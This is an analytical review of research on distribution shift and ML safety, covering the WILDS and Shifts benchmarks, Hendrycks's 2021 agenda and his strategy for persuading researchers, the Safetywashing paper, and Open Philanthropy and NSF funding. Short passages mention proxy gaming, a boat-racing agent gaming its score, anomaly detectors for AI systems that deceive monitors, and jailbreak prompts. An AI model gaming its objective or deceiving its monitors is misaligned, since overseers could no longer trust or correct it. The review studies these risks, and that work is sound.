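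Each camera has a fixed background and photographs its own mix of animals. If one camera mostly photographs impala, a model can learn to associate that background with impala, much as a pneumonia model can use the hospital's identity. Koh and colleagues think this probably explains much of the drop, though they did not test it.

The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photographs that the model identifies correctly with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right. Suppose 990 photographs show impala and 10 show ocelots, and a model labels them all impala. Its accuracy is 99%, but its F1 is about 0.995 for impala and 0 for ocelots, so its macro F1 is about 0.50.

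At new cameras, macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Whether this is a serious failure depends on the use. A conservationist tracking endangered animals would care about the drop in macro F1, but someone sorting photographs of common species might hardly notice the drop in accuracy. The results also varied with the choice of cameras. On the 32 cameras used for choosing settings, macro F1 was higher than on the test cameras, at 37.4, but accuracy was lower, at 62.7%.

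Koh and colleagues did not repeat the Camelyon17 check of adding some test data to the training set. They expected that randomly splitting so many cameras would make the training and test cameras about equally hard, but they also saw large differences between cameras and recommended the check for future work.

MegaDetector, a model trained on a large outside collection, finds the animal in the picture and usually improves identification. Combining the predictions for a burst of photographs also helps. The baseline experiments used neither of these existing methods, to keep the comparisons controlled.

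### Methods built for shift

Koh and colleagues also tested three published methods that use the domain labels. CORAL penalises a network when the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each domain. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) concentrates training on whichever domain currently has the highest error.

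| Method | Camelyon17, new hospital | iWildCam, new cameras | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3 | 31.0 | 56.0 |
| CORAL | 59.5 | 32.8 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 64.2 | 15.1 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 | 23.9 | 70.0 |

Ordinary training had the best out-of-distribution score on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL was slightly ahead on iWildCam, but over only three training runs. The clear exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO gained 14 points by giving more weight to a group that was rare in training. CORAL and IRM also gained there, but only because the researchers' implementations happened to sample the rare group more often.

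The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate for it and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. This advantage is unlikely to explain results as poor as IRM's on iWildCam, where they suspected a flaw in how the penalty is estimated. They noted that a study of older benchmarks had found the same pattern.

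The WILDS paper concluded that the field needed new training methods. Its results also fit a less ambitious conclusion, that people who know how hospitals or cameras differ should deal with those differences directly. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon had made a similar argument about better test sets for medical images.

### Choosing shifts that lower performance

Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift was realistic, it made ordinary models substantially worse, and the training data gave a method something to learn from. They tried several other real shifts but left them out because they reduced performance only slightly.

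| Data | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs | From a mixture of day and night to no daytime images | Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.7% |
| Driving photographs | From New York to California | Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.9% |
| Amazon reviews | From 2000–2013 to 2014–2018 | At most 1.1 points worse than a model trained on the later years |
| Yelp reviews | From 2006–2013 to 2014–2019 | At most 3.1 points worse than a model trained on the later years |

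The driving task only required models to recognise which kinds of object appeared in a picture. Other researchers had found larger drops in performance on the same photographs when models had to locate the objects, so the size of the drop depends on the task as well as the shift.

Data on police stops in New York showed a different problem. A model predicted which people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. With the alarm threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, the model was right about 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged and 36.2% of the white ones. When it was trained only on stops of Black pedestrians, the figure for them was no better, at 13.1%, so a mismatch between training and test data did not cause the disparity. Koh and colleagues, who stress that they oppose the policy behind the stops, suspect that biased policing made the records less informative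 for some groups.

WILDS also left out a genetics dataset on which scores generally did fall in new cell types. Training on it was unstable, and no model could fit all the cell types at once, even with examples of each.

The selection rule makes sense for a benchmark, because a dataset where ordinary models lose no performance can't show whether a new method helps. But the rule also guaranteed that all ten datasets would show a drop, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how often real shifts do harm. Adding back the excluded datasets would not fix this, because they are only examples of what the team considered, and many of the candidates came from specialists who already struggled with distribution shift.

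In its abstract, WILDS describes distribution shifts as ubiquitous in real deployments. That is plausible, but the table of excluded datasets shows that some real shifts barely reduce performance. WILDS establishes that large drops in performance occur in a wide range of realistic tasks and that three well-known methods mostly failed to prevent them.

Koh and colleagues tried to separate drops in performance caused by distribution shift from those caused by harder test data. If wheat grows more densely in the test countries, any model will count it less accurately there, even one trained on those fields. So for four datasets, they took the in-distribution score from models trained on some data from the test domains and tested only on those domains. For the other six, this was impractical or they thought it unnecessary, so some of the difference in scores could reflect harder test data.

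### The case for the benchmark

Koh and colleagues justify the benchmark entirely by present uses of machine learning. They want models that people can deploy reliably, and they begin with hospitals and wildlife cameras. Their main text does not mention alignment or long-term risk, and their long reference list omits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda, which had at least a few sentences on larger accidents. In the acknowledgements, they thank Steinhardt and Hendrycks for advice and list Open Philanthropy among the funders, but only readers who knew who these were would see any connection with long-term risk.

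The WILDS paper cites the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues in its first paragraph, to support the point that developers often train a model at a few hospitals and then use it at others. This is a fair use of the study. An appendix less accurately cites Beede and colleagues' study of Thai eye clinics as showing that differences between sites reduced a model's accuracy, which the study did not measure.

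Jayashree Kalpathy-Cramer made the same case in an invited talk, *Distribution Shifts in Healthcare* (2022), with examples from eye medicine, cancer and radiology. She spoke at the Principles of Distribution Shift workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where the WILDS paper had appeared a year earlier. In her abstract, she warns that even subtle shifts can lead to "catastrophic failures of models" and ends with a plea to work with clinicians. "Catastrophic" here describes a medical model that stops working, not the kind of catastrophe that worried Bostrom. Kalpathy-Cramer also emphasized constantly monitoring input data and measuring shifts better, whereas WILDS mainly compares ways of training models.

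### Better models and new domains

Several studies had found that models with better in-distribution scores also tend to have better out-of-distribution scores. Koh and colleagues cite three of them, including one that Koh, Sagawa and Percy Liang co-wrote. If the two scores rise together, the easiest way to improve a model's performance at a new hospital may be to build a better model in general. This would weaken the case for special research on distribution shift, although developers would still need to test at new sites to measure the remaining drop in performance.

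The benchmark's own results include examples for and against this pattern.

| Dataset and method | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Py150, ordinary training | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Py150, Group DRO | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| Py150, IRM | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Camelyon17, ordinary training, settings chosen on familiar hospitals | 98.7 | 65.8 |
| Camelyon17, ordinary training, settings chosen on the fourth hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
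| Camelyon17, CORAL | 95.4 | 59.5 |

On the code dataset, the models rank in the same order on familiar and new repositories. IRM reduces the gap between the two from 7.5 points to 3.0 by doing worse on both, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The rankings don't match on Camelyon17, where the settings that gave nearly perfect results at familiar hospitals gave worse ones at the new hospital.

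The Camelyon17 results also support what D'Amour and colleagues wrote about underspecification. With settings chosen on familiar hospitals, the standard deviation between training runs was 0.1 points at those hospitals and 4.9 at the new one, so runs that looked identical to the developer performed very differently at the new hospital. Across most of the benchmark, however, Koh and colleagues found that runs varied about as much on new domains as on familiar ones. They suggest this may be because they trained on several domains and chose their settings using domains not seen in training.

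Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, makes these comparisons harder to interpret. The iWildCam and Py150 models in the original experiments were pretrained, while the Camelyon17 models were not. Koh and colleagues kept the code used for pretraining out of Py150's test set and set up a separate leaderboard for methods that use extra data. But the test files come from public repositories, so they may be in the training data of a later language model that learned from a large share of public code. A high score from such a model would not show that it can handle unfamiliar code.

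### Measuring whether a model knows it may be wrong

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues asked for models that perform well on new data and detect when they are performing badly. The WILDS scores measure only performance on new data. Koh and colleagues mention letting a model abstain when it is uncertain, but leave this for future work.

In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) combined the two aims in one score. They replace a model's predictions with correct answers, starting with those to which the model assigns the most uncertainty, and plot the remaining error against the share of predictions kept. The score is the area under this curve, and smaller is better.

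Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 scans wrong, and its uncertainty is highest on those 20. A doctor who checks the 20 most uncertain scans removes every error, and the area is 0.02. Another model gets only 10 wrong, but its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. Checking 20 scans then removes two errors on average, and the area is 0.05. The less accurate model gets the better score, which is reasonable if a doctor is available to check the uncertain scans.

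The original Shifts benchmark covered weather forecasting, translation and predicting the movement of vehicles. Malinin and colleagues added two tasks, estimating the power used by cargo ships and outlining damaged tissue in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They trained the scan models on patients from France and the Netherlands and tested them on patients from Ljubljana and Lausanne. The score for how well the outlines matched the experts' fell by more than 10 points. A newer type of network scored about 2 points higher than an older one throughout, but its score fell about as much as the older one's at the new sites.

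Malinin and colleagues criticise WILDS for assuming that a model is given the domain of its data, both in training and in use. This is fair for training, but in use WILDS provides the domain label only for some tasks, and the label of a new hospital is no use to the model on its own. Their own benchmark has the same limitation that the selection rule creates for WILDS. They divided the brain scans to create a clear shift between familiar and new sites, so the drop in performance they measured does not show what a typical hospital should expect.

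## Unsolved Problems in ML Safety, 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda from September 2021, argues mostly from present uses of machine learning, as the WILDS paper had. But its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley, also had long-term risk in mind, and he publicly explained why he and his co-authors had not emphasized it. The co-authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google and Schulman and Steinhardt, who had both co-written the 2016 agenda.

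Hendrycks and colleagues define safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare events with severe effects. The agenda has four areas.

| Area | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks | A car meets a stop sign printed on someone's shirt |
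| Monitoring | Notice hazards and hidden faults in a model | A detector warns an operator about unfamiliar input |
| Alignment | Give systems the right goals and get them to pursue those goals | A boat-racing program collects points and never finishes the race |
| External safety | Protect the institutions and computers around an AI system | Software finds and repairs security holes |

Distribution shift belongs to both robustness and monitoring. These correspond to the two aims Amodei and colleagues set in 2016, performing well on new data and noticing when performance is bad. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted robustness research to cover agents that competently do the wrong thing, such as an assistant that can book flights but picks the wrong destination.

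### The examples in the agenda

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" opens by listing medical settings, roads and military command centres as places where unsafe machine learning could kill people. Medicine plays almost no part in the rest of the argument. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not describe any failed hospital system, although Zech's pneumonia study had come out three years earlier.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives more attention to roads, and its clearest example of machine learning failing on unfamiliar input is the stop sign. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an electronic display, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, so even an enormous driving dataset contains few examples of it.

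The other examples are analogies. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and then to one another, and about a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that computer systems can both cause rare events and fail because of them. They don't claim the trading systems had learned from data.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that competition leads companies to neglect safety. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with a rival, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. This example is a reason to doubt that the market will make AI safe, but it is not evidence about distribution shift.

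"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" cites COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis as rare events that even large groups of people handled badly. Hendrycks and his co-authors infer that future systems will need to be more reliable than humans. The diagnostic models that Roberts and colleagues reviewed would have suited an argument about robustness better, but the paper does not use them here.

The case for starting early rests mainly on the history of engineering. A report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers left security for later, and people have spent decades patching it. This reasoning largely avoids Raji and Dobbe's criticism, because it already assumes that organisations cause accidents. It also gives less support to any particular technique, since someone could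 accept all of it and still decide that AI companies need stricter regulators more than they need robust models.

### Hendrycks's strategy

In issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest for people interested in alignment, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) so as not to alienate readers. They had left existential risk implicit, or called it "permanent catastrophe", because they expected readers to dismiss it. He hoped to win researchers over with "interesting problems" and by making safety work prestigious, rather than with philosophical arguments about alignment.

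The agenda contains a dozen problems, any of which could leave AI systems unsafe. He thought they needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the machine learning field to work on safety. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had supplied many alignment researchers but had far too few members for this. He thought research agendas exclusively about AGI would never attract enough people in time. He also expected researchers who had not learned to deal with existing risks to be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones.

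These are all empirical claims, and Hendrycks offered little evidence for them. Whether thousands of people are needed depends on how progress happens. He expected it to come from many small improvements, which a few dedicated researchers could not produce alone. If a handful of ideas turned out to matter most, a small group might be enough.

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling*, a pilot survey, offers some evidence that machine learning researchers dislike talk of existential risk. Vael Gates and a colleague asked 28 researchers who had recently published conference papers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The respondents preferred technical material written by people in their own field, and several objected to philosophical approaches or a focus on existential risk. They gave the highest ratings to a series of blog posts by Steinhardt and the lowest to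 an essay by Joseph Carlsmith on the danger of AI systems that seek power.

The survey measured whether people liked a text, agreed with it and found it informative, none of which shows that they would change what they work on. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts, which barely mention alignment, and carry on as before. Gates's talk tied for second even though, according to the same commenter, all of it was about alignment and existential risk. The participants knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have affected their ratings. Another commenter wondered how the 2021 agenda would have done, but the survey did not include it.

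Hendrycks gave no evidence that habits formed on present risks carry over to future ones. A researcher who makes scan-reading models more reliable might become curious about more powerful systems, or might equally conclude that ordinary engineering is already handling the problem. Hendrycks claimed only that the field would be easier to persuade, which could be true even if very few people changed direction.

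But Hendrycks thought the problems themselves mattered for catastrophic risk. If he was right, the strategy can work without persuading many people, because someone who never thinks about AGI could still reduce that risk by working on one of the problems.

### From robustness to catastrophe

In the newsletter, Hendrycks connected each problem in the agenda to existential risk. A powerful agent that becomes unreliable in a new situation might start vigorously pursuing the wrong goal. Anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before, could reveal engineered microorganisms, malicious users or AI systems that deceive people. Resistance to deliberate attacks would help against proxy gaming, where a system exploits flaws in the measure that stands in for what people want.

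He had in mind far higher reliability than benchmarks like WILDS require. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) measure reliability in "nines" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The WILDS tumour models had about 1.2 nines at familiar hospitals and 0.5 at the new one. A method that closed this gap would be valuable to a hospital, but the system would still fail in about one of 15 cases.

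The connection the agenda itself spells out is between robustness and proxy gaming, and a simple model can test it. Suppose a neural network scores plans by how much people would value the results, and an agent carries out the plan with the highest score. The network makes a serious mistake on a small fraction of plans, scoring a terrible plan above every good one. The table shows the chance that the agent picks a terrible plan from a random set.

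| Plans the agent compares | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network overrates 1 plan in 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Network overrates 1 plan in 10,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |

Making the network ten times as reliable helps a great deal against an agent that compares 1,000 plans. Comparing 10,000 plans cancels that gain, and an agent that deliberately looked for the network's mistakes would find them even sooner. The connection therefore holds for robustness against a determined search, but it is much weaker for robustness to a new hospital or camera, where nothing is searching for the model's mistakes.

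Another limit is that robustness cannot correct a poorly chosen objective. In the boat race, the agent drove the wrong way, caught fire and hit other boats, and still got a high score. The game awarded points by fixed rules rather than through a network the agent could fool, so greater robustness would have changed nothing. The points were a poor measure of good racing. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise, but that is true only if the model also describes the right values. Describing the wrong values is the kind of error that Steinhardt had distinguished from factual mistakes in 2015.

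"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" reports that anomaly detectors for large images could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual if they had never encountered noise before. A deceptive system would be harder to detect, since it would have a reason to look ordinary.

### Whether capable models become robust anyway

If more capable models also handle new data better, research aimed specifically at robustness may be unnecessary, and someone worried about catastrophe might even consider it harmful. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that general ability can help or harm safety, because a smarter system makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user. They call a gain in general ability that comes from safety research a "capabilities externality". They want researchers to report how a method affects both safety scores and ordinary performance, such as accuracy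 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

They applied this test to anomaly detection. Vision models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to detect anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without making the model much more accurate. By that test, work on anomaly detection could make AI safer than it would otherwise be.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to many more safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. The paper challenged parts of the 2021 agenda, and that agenda's lead author, Hendrycks, by then at the Center for AI Safety, supplied the idea.

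For language models, the researchers took scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and they took it as a measure of general capability. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability.

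| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Real photographs that vision models find difficult | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Sentences that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards | −31.4% |
| PGD | Tiny changes to a photograph, calculated to mislead the model | −41.8% |
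| Brier score, language and vision | Calibration mixed with accuracy | 95.5% and 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error, language and vision | Calibration alone | 20.1% and 15.2% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5%. ImageNet-A is the measure in the table closest to ordinary distribution shift because it uses unaltered natural photographs, and models rank on it almost exactly as they do on ImageNet. Resistance to deliberate attacks, the kind of robustness that matters most for proxy gaming, did not improve with general ability.

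The calibration figures are so far apart because the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what happened, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A developer could therefore halve a model's Brier score by making it more accurate, then claim to have improved its calibration.

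These results suggest that, of the two aims from 2016, general progress is likely to help models perform well on difficult inputs but much less likely to help them indicate when their outputs are unreliable. Ren and his co-authors also found higher calibration error in chat models than in the base models they were built from. However, they measured calibration on standard tests, while the 2021 agenda had called calibration on unfamiliar data the greater challenge, and they did not cover anomaly detection.

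There are reasons not to conclude that robustness research is pointless. A rank correlation doesn't measure how good the models are. If five models rank in the same order on easy and difficult photographs, the correlation is 100%, even if the best model gets only one difficult photograph in ten right. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should leave such problems to larger models and work on ones that scale will not solve. But a hospital has to decide whether to use the model it has now, and if it waits for a better one, it will still need a way to tell when that one is good enough.

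None of their tests used a change of hospital, and the WILDS tumour results had shown that a better score at familiar hospitals does not always carry over to a new one. The PGD figure comes from 63 models whose developers had all trained them to resist attacks, so the negative correlation may partly reflect how much accuracy each developer chose to give up. A low correlation also doesn't by itself make a benchmark useful, as Ren and his co-authors acknowledge, because a test that gave models random scores would have one too.

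A benchmark that tracks capability can still be fair if researchers use it to compare methods on a single model, but Ren and his co-authors argue that such rules rarely last. Early research on corrupted images used scores that controlled for a model's ordinary ability, but later papers gradually returned to scores without that control.

Their argument weakens the long-term case for robustness research more than the near-term one. A doctor benefits from a more reliable scan reader whether or not the improvement also made the model more capable in general, but someone worried about catastrophe has to ask what else that capability makes possible. Ren and his co-authors explicitly advise against fixating on the flaws of present models and recommend working on those that will remain in future ones, which is nearly the opposite of the near-term framing.

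### Whether the agenda misled its readers

Hendrycks's commentary shows that he and his co-authors chose some of their arguments for their persuasive effect. One section of the agenda warns that a system may break its task into smaller goals and then pursue those at the expense of the original. Hendrycks wrote that they explained this with ideas from systems theory because they expected other people to find that more convincing. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he and a co-author discussed many of the same problems in terms of existential risk. They said that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of it.

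Someone deciding whether to spend years on robustness might reasonably want to know the motives of the people recommending it. Leaving out a main motive also protects it from criticism, because the machine learning researchers best placed to find flaws in the argument about catastrophe could not do so if they never saw it.

The motive was only partly hidden, however. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns about AI systems that deceive their monitors or seek power. Its appendix rates each problem partly by whether progress would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes", and the acknowledgements mention Hendrycks's fellowship from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks also described the strategy publicly. When he and others organised a workshop at a major machine learning conference, the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, linked to both the academic agenda and the post about existential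 risk. But the announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where few readers needed persuading that existential risk mattered.

Commenters on the *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* survey argued about the same issue. One was frightened by the idea of choosing arguments because they persuade. Another, who had suggested starting with uncontroversial points, replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for people who reject existential risk to approach him in the same way. The 2021 agenda meets that standard fairly easily, because a critic of long-term concerns who wrote about hospital failures without stating her views on extinction would not be deceiving anyone.

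The agenda's stated reasons were mostly true. Whether they were also sufficient, as the defence claims, depends on what the reader had to decide. They show that robustness deserves attention, but not which robustness project would reduce the risk Hendrycks had in mind. Suppose a researcher improves a car's recognition of odd stop signs by training a larger model. She has done what the agenda asked, and passengers are safer. But by the standard of *Safetywashing*, she may have added mostly capability, and nothing in the agenda's account of road accidents would have led her to check.

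The omission therefore probably hurt Hendrycks more than it hurt his readers, who could get the promised benefits. His 2022 guide with Mazeika was much more direct, with "x-risk" in the title and a worksheet for researchers to describe how their own papers affected x-risk.

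## Who paid for the research, and on what grounds

Hendrycks had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy when he wrote the 2021 agenda, and Open Philanthropy also helped fund WILDS. Both works argued mainly from present uses of machine learning, but the funder gave the money because of long-term risk. Funders usually publish a short explanation of each grant, so we can compare their reasons with those given in the papers.

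### Grants to Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford and the last author on WILDS, received grants from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 and 2021 agendas, received an Open Philanthropy grant after becoming a professor at Berkeley.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Liang | $255,160 | Algorithms that behave predictably when conditions change |
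| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Liang | $1,337,600 over four years | AI safety and alignment |
| Open Philanthropy, 2019 | Steinhardt | $1,111,000 over three years | Robustness, learning people's values, combining their preferences |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Liang | $1,500,000 over three years | Technical progress, and young researchers for alignment |

Liang's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, a proposal funded by the Future of Life Institute, is almost entirely about distribution shift. Liang writes that learning algorithms assume similar conditions in training and testing, that changes in users' preferences or a failed sensor often break this assumption, and that the resulting failures are often silent. The examples are hypothetical, such as a self-driving car that does well in most conditions and very badly in a natural disaster. Another example, closer to alignment,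 is a car that passes its tests without understanding the human values behind the right answers. The proposal does not mention superintelligence or extinction, although the institute was concerned about both.

Part of the plan was to replace ordinary training, which minimises average error, with minimax optimisation. Minimax optimisation takes a family of distributions that the model might encounter and minimises the model's error on whichever of them it handles worst.

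Suppose one driving model makes errors on 2% of dry scenes and 20% of wet ones, and another makes errors on 6% and 8%. If 95% of the training scenes are dry, the average error rates are 2.9% and 6.1%, so ordinary training selects the first model. If the family of test distributions includes every mixture of dry and wet scenes, the worst-case error rates are 20% and 8%, so minimax training selects the second. These worst-case rates don't cover snow, because snow is outside the family.

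Group DRO, which Koh and colleagues later tested in WILDS, uses the same idea. Its family of distributions consists of mixtures of the training domains, so it offers no guarantee at a new hospital or camera. Liang had planned for this limitation by also proposing tests that would run while the system was in use, detect when its assumptions no longer held, and switch it to a reasonable fallback.

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) gives the funder's reasons in more detail. The grant was one of several planned for leading AI researchers. Through these grants, Open Philanthropy wanted to build a pipeline for younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and establish AI safety as a field of research. The money would support Liang and three graduate students from July 2017 to July 2021, and Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time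 on the work.

Liang expected to start with some of these four topics: resistance to deliberate attacks, checking that machine learning software does what it should, models that estimate their own uncertainty, and instructing systems in ordinary language. The work on uncertainty is close to the 2016 agenda's aim that a model should detect when it is performing badly. The list did not include performing well on data from new hospitals or cameras, the main subject of WILDS.

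Liang thought he could make measurable progress on these topics, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy noted that this second benefit would be much harder to evaluate. Liang also expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to those risks, which might bring more and better researchers to work on them. This connection usually goes unstated when the research is justified by near-term problems, but Liang and Open Philanthropy described it as a question they hoped to answer.

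Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most important, mostly because they had different intuitions about what would work. Its two technical advisers also disagreed with each other, though both recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy left Liang's research directions open and planned to discuss them with him regularly. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, had been sceptical of one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was probably useful.

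This flexibility makes sense if the aim is to build a field, because a respected researcher who follows a funder's list may do worse work and attract fewer students. But it also means we can infer little from the grant's purpose about the papers it paid for. Open Philanthropy was, however, "highly confident" that Liang himself shared its interests and values. It thought the most likely reason not to renew the grant would be that he decided alignment research didn't suit him or his students.

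Open Philanthropy renewed the grant, hoping the new money would speed up technical progress and help build a pipeline of younger researchers "to work on AI alignment". It had said in 2017 that renewal would depend partly on how well the programme had served as a pipeline, so the renewal suggests it was fairly satisfied. It did not say in the short announcement how many of Liang's students had gone into alignment.

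Open Philanthropy's grant to Steinhardt also combined the two fields. Open Philanthropy listed robustness alongside value learning (inferring what people want) and described all of it as relevant to potential risks from AI. A funder who accepts Steinhardt's 2015 distinction between factual errors and wrong values has good reason to pay for both.

### Fellowships for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy also supported students directly. Its four classes of AI fellows from 2019 to 2022 had 33 members and cost an estimated $7.5 million in total. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) says that ten students were chosen from more than 380 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. Open Philanthropy told them to think for themselves about which research would be most valuable.

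Hendrycks was in this class. His entry says he measured and improved how models perform in unforeseen situations outside their training distribution, and was working on tests of whether models share human values. Frances Ding, another of Steinhardt's students, wanted to make machine learning more reliable and to develop algorithms for changing environments. Cody Coleman worked on making machine learning cheaper and easier to deploy. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues thank Hendrycks and Coleman for their advice.

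Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) describes eleven students, and seven of the descriptions mention aligning AI or AI that is aligned with people, compared with only Hendrycks's in 2020. The newer fellows still worked on distribution shift. Adam Gleave studied robustness outside the training distribution for systems that learn by trial and error, and Maksym Andriushchenko studied resistance to attacks and how well models generalise when the data change. Johannes Treutlein was developing models whose objectives stay the same on unfamiliar data. Zhijing Jin regarded using causal methods to make language models more robust as part of alignment.

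By 2022, some young researchers were explicitly working on distribution shift as an alignment problem. But the evidence comes from short profiles on a funder's website, and students who wanted to please that funder had a reason to emphasize alignment. The funder had also selected people interested in long-term effects. The change in wording could reflect a change in the students, a change in how the funder chose them, or the growing acceptance of the word "alignment" in universities.

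### The funding of WILDS

In their acknowledgements, Koh and colleagues say that an Open Philanthropy award and a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project, but they don't specify which Open Philanthropy award. The 2017 grant to Liang is the obvious candidate, because it was still running when the benchmark appeared and several authors were at Stanford.

The funder and the researchers gave different but compatible purposes. Open Philanthropy hoped the work would help with catastrophic risks, while Koh and colleagues wanted models that people could deploy reliably. A method that makes models work better in new hospitals might also be useful for very capable systems, but people can use the benchmark's data without believing this.

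Liang hoped the work would clarify how reliability research relates to risks from advanced AI. It is harder to see how WILDS did this, because the paper left the question to readers who were already thinking about it.

The acknowledgements also list many organisations with other interests, including Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, the health insurer UnitedHealth Group, the US Army Research Office and DARPA, the US defence research agency, which has run its own programmes on novelty and assured autonomy. Much of this support probably came through individual authors' laboratories. Open Philanthropy's name on the list doesn't make WILDS a project about extinction, just as UnitedHealth's doesn't make it a project about health insurance. Open Philanthropy did fund the project itself, though, so its connection is closer than that of a company that supported one author's laboratory.

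Chelsea Finn of Stanford, another author of the benchmark, also appears on an Open Philanthropy page about grants concerned with risks from advanced AI, as does Tatsunori Hashimoto, whom Koh and colleagues thanked. The funder's connections with this group of researchers therefore went beyond one grant.

### A government programme with a long-term partner

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two rounds, with about nine awards in each. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total, and classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

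NSF justified the programme in terms that most computer scientists would accept. AI systems were becoming larger and more capable, and people were using them in medicine, criminal justice, finance and vehicles. A fixed test set gives only limited assurance about conditions nobody has seen before. NSF therefore wanted systems that are robust to extreme events, and better ways to notice hazards and strange behaviour after deployment. In its description of the programme, NSF does not mention extinction or any other long-term catastrophe, or cite a particular failure in a hospital or anywhere else.

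NSF brings reliability and alignment together in one sentence, which lists "reporting unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution, and competently achieving unintended objectives" as examples of silent failures. The first is the problem Amodei had seen in speech recognisers, and the second is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues had asked robustness researchers to study in 2021. A researcher could apply for funding because of either concern without mentioning the other.

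NSF would not fund projects that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures. The researcher in the earlier example, who made a car better at reading odd stop signs by training a larger model, would have had trouble qualifying. Applicants also had to define safety precisely, state the assumptions under which it held, and test whether their methods achieved it. The larger projects had to run experiments on a real learning system.

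NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. Agencies normally divide work this way, but the exclusion fit poorly with Hendrycks's case, because researchers usually use deliberate attacks to study the kind of robustness that matters most for proxy gaming. Researchers could still have applied with a project on proxy gaming by arguing that no hostile person was involved.

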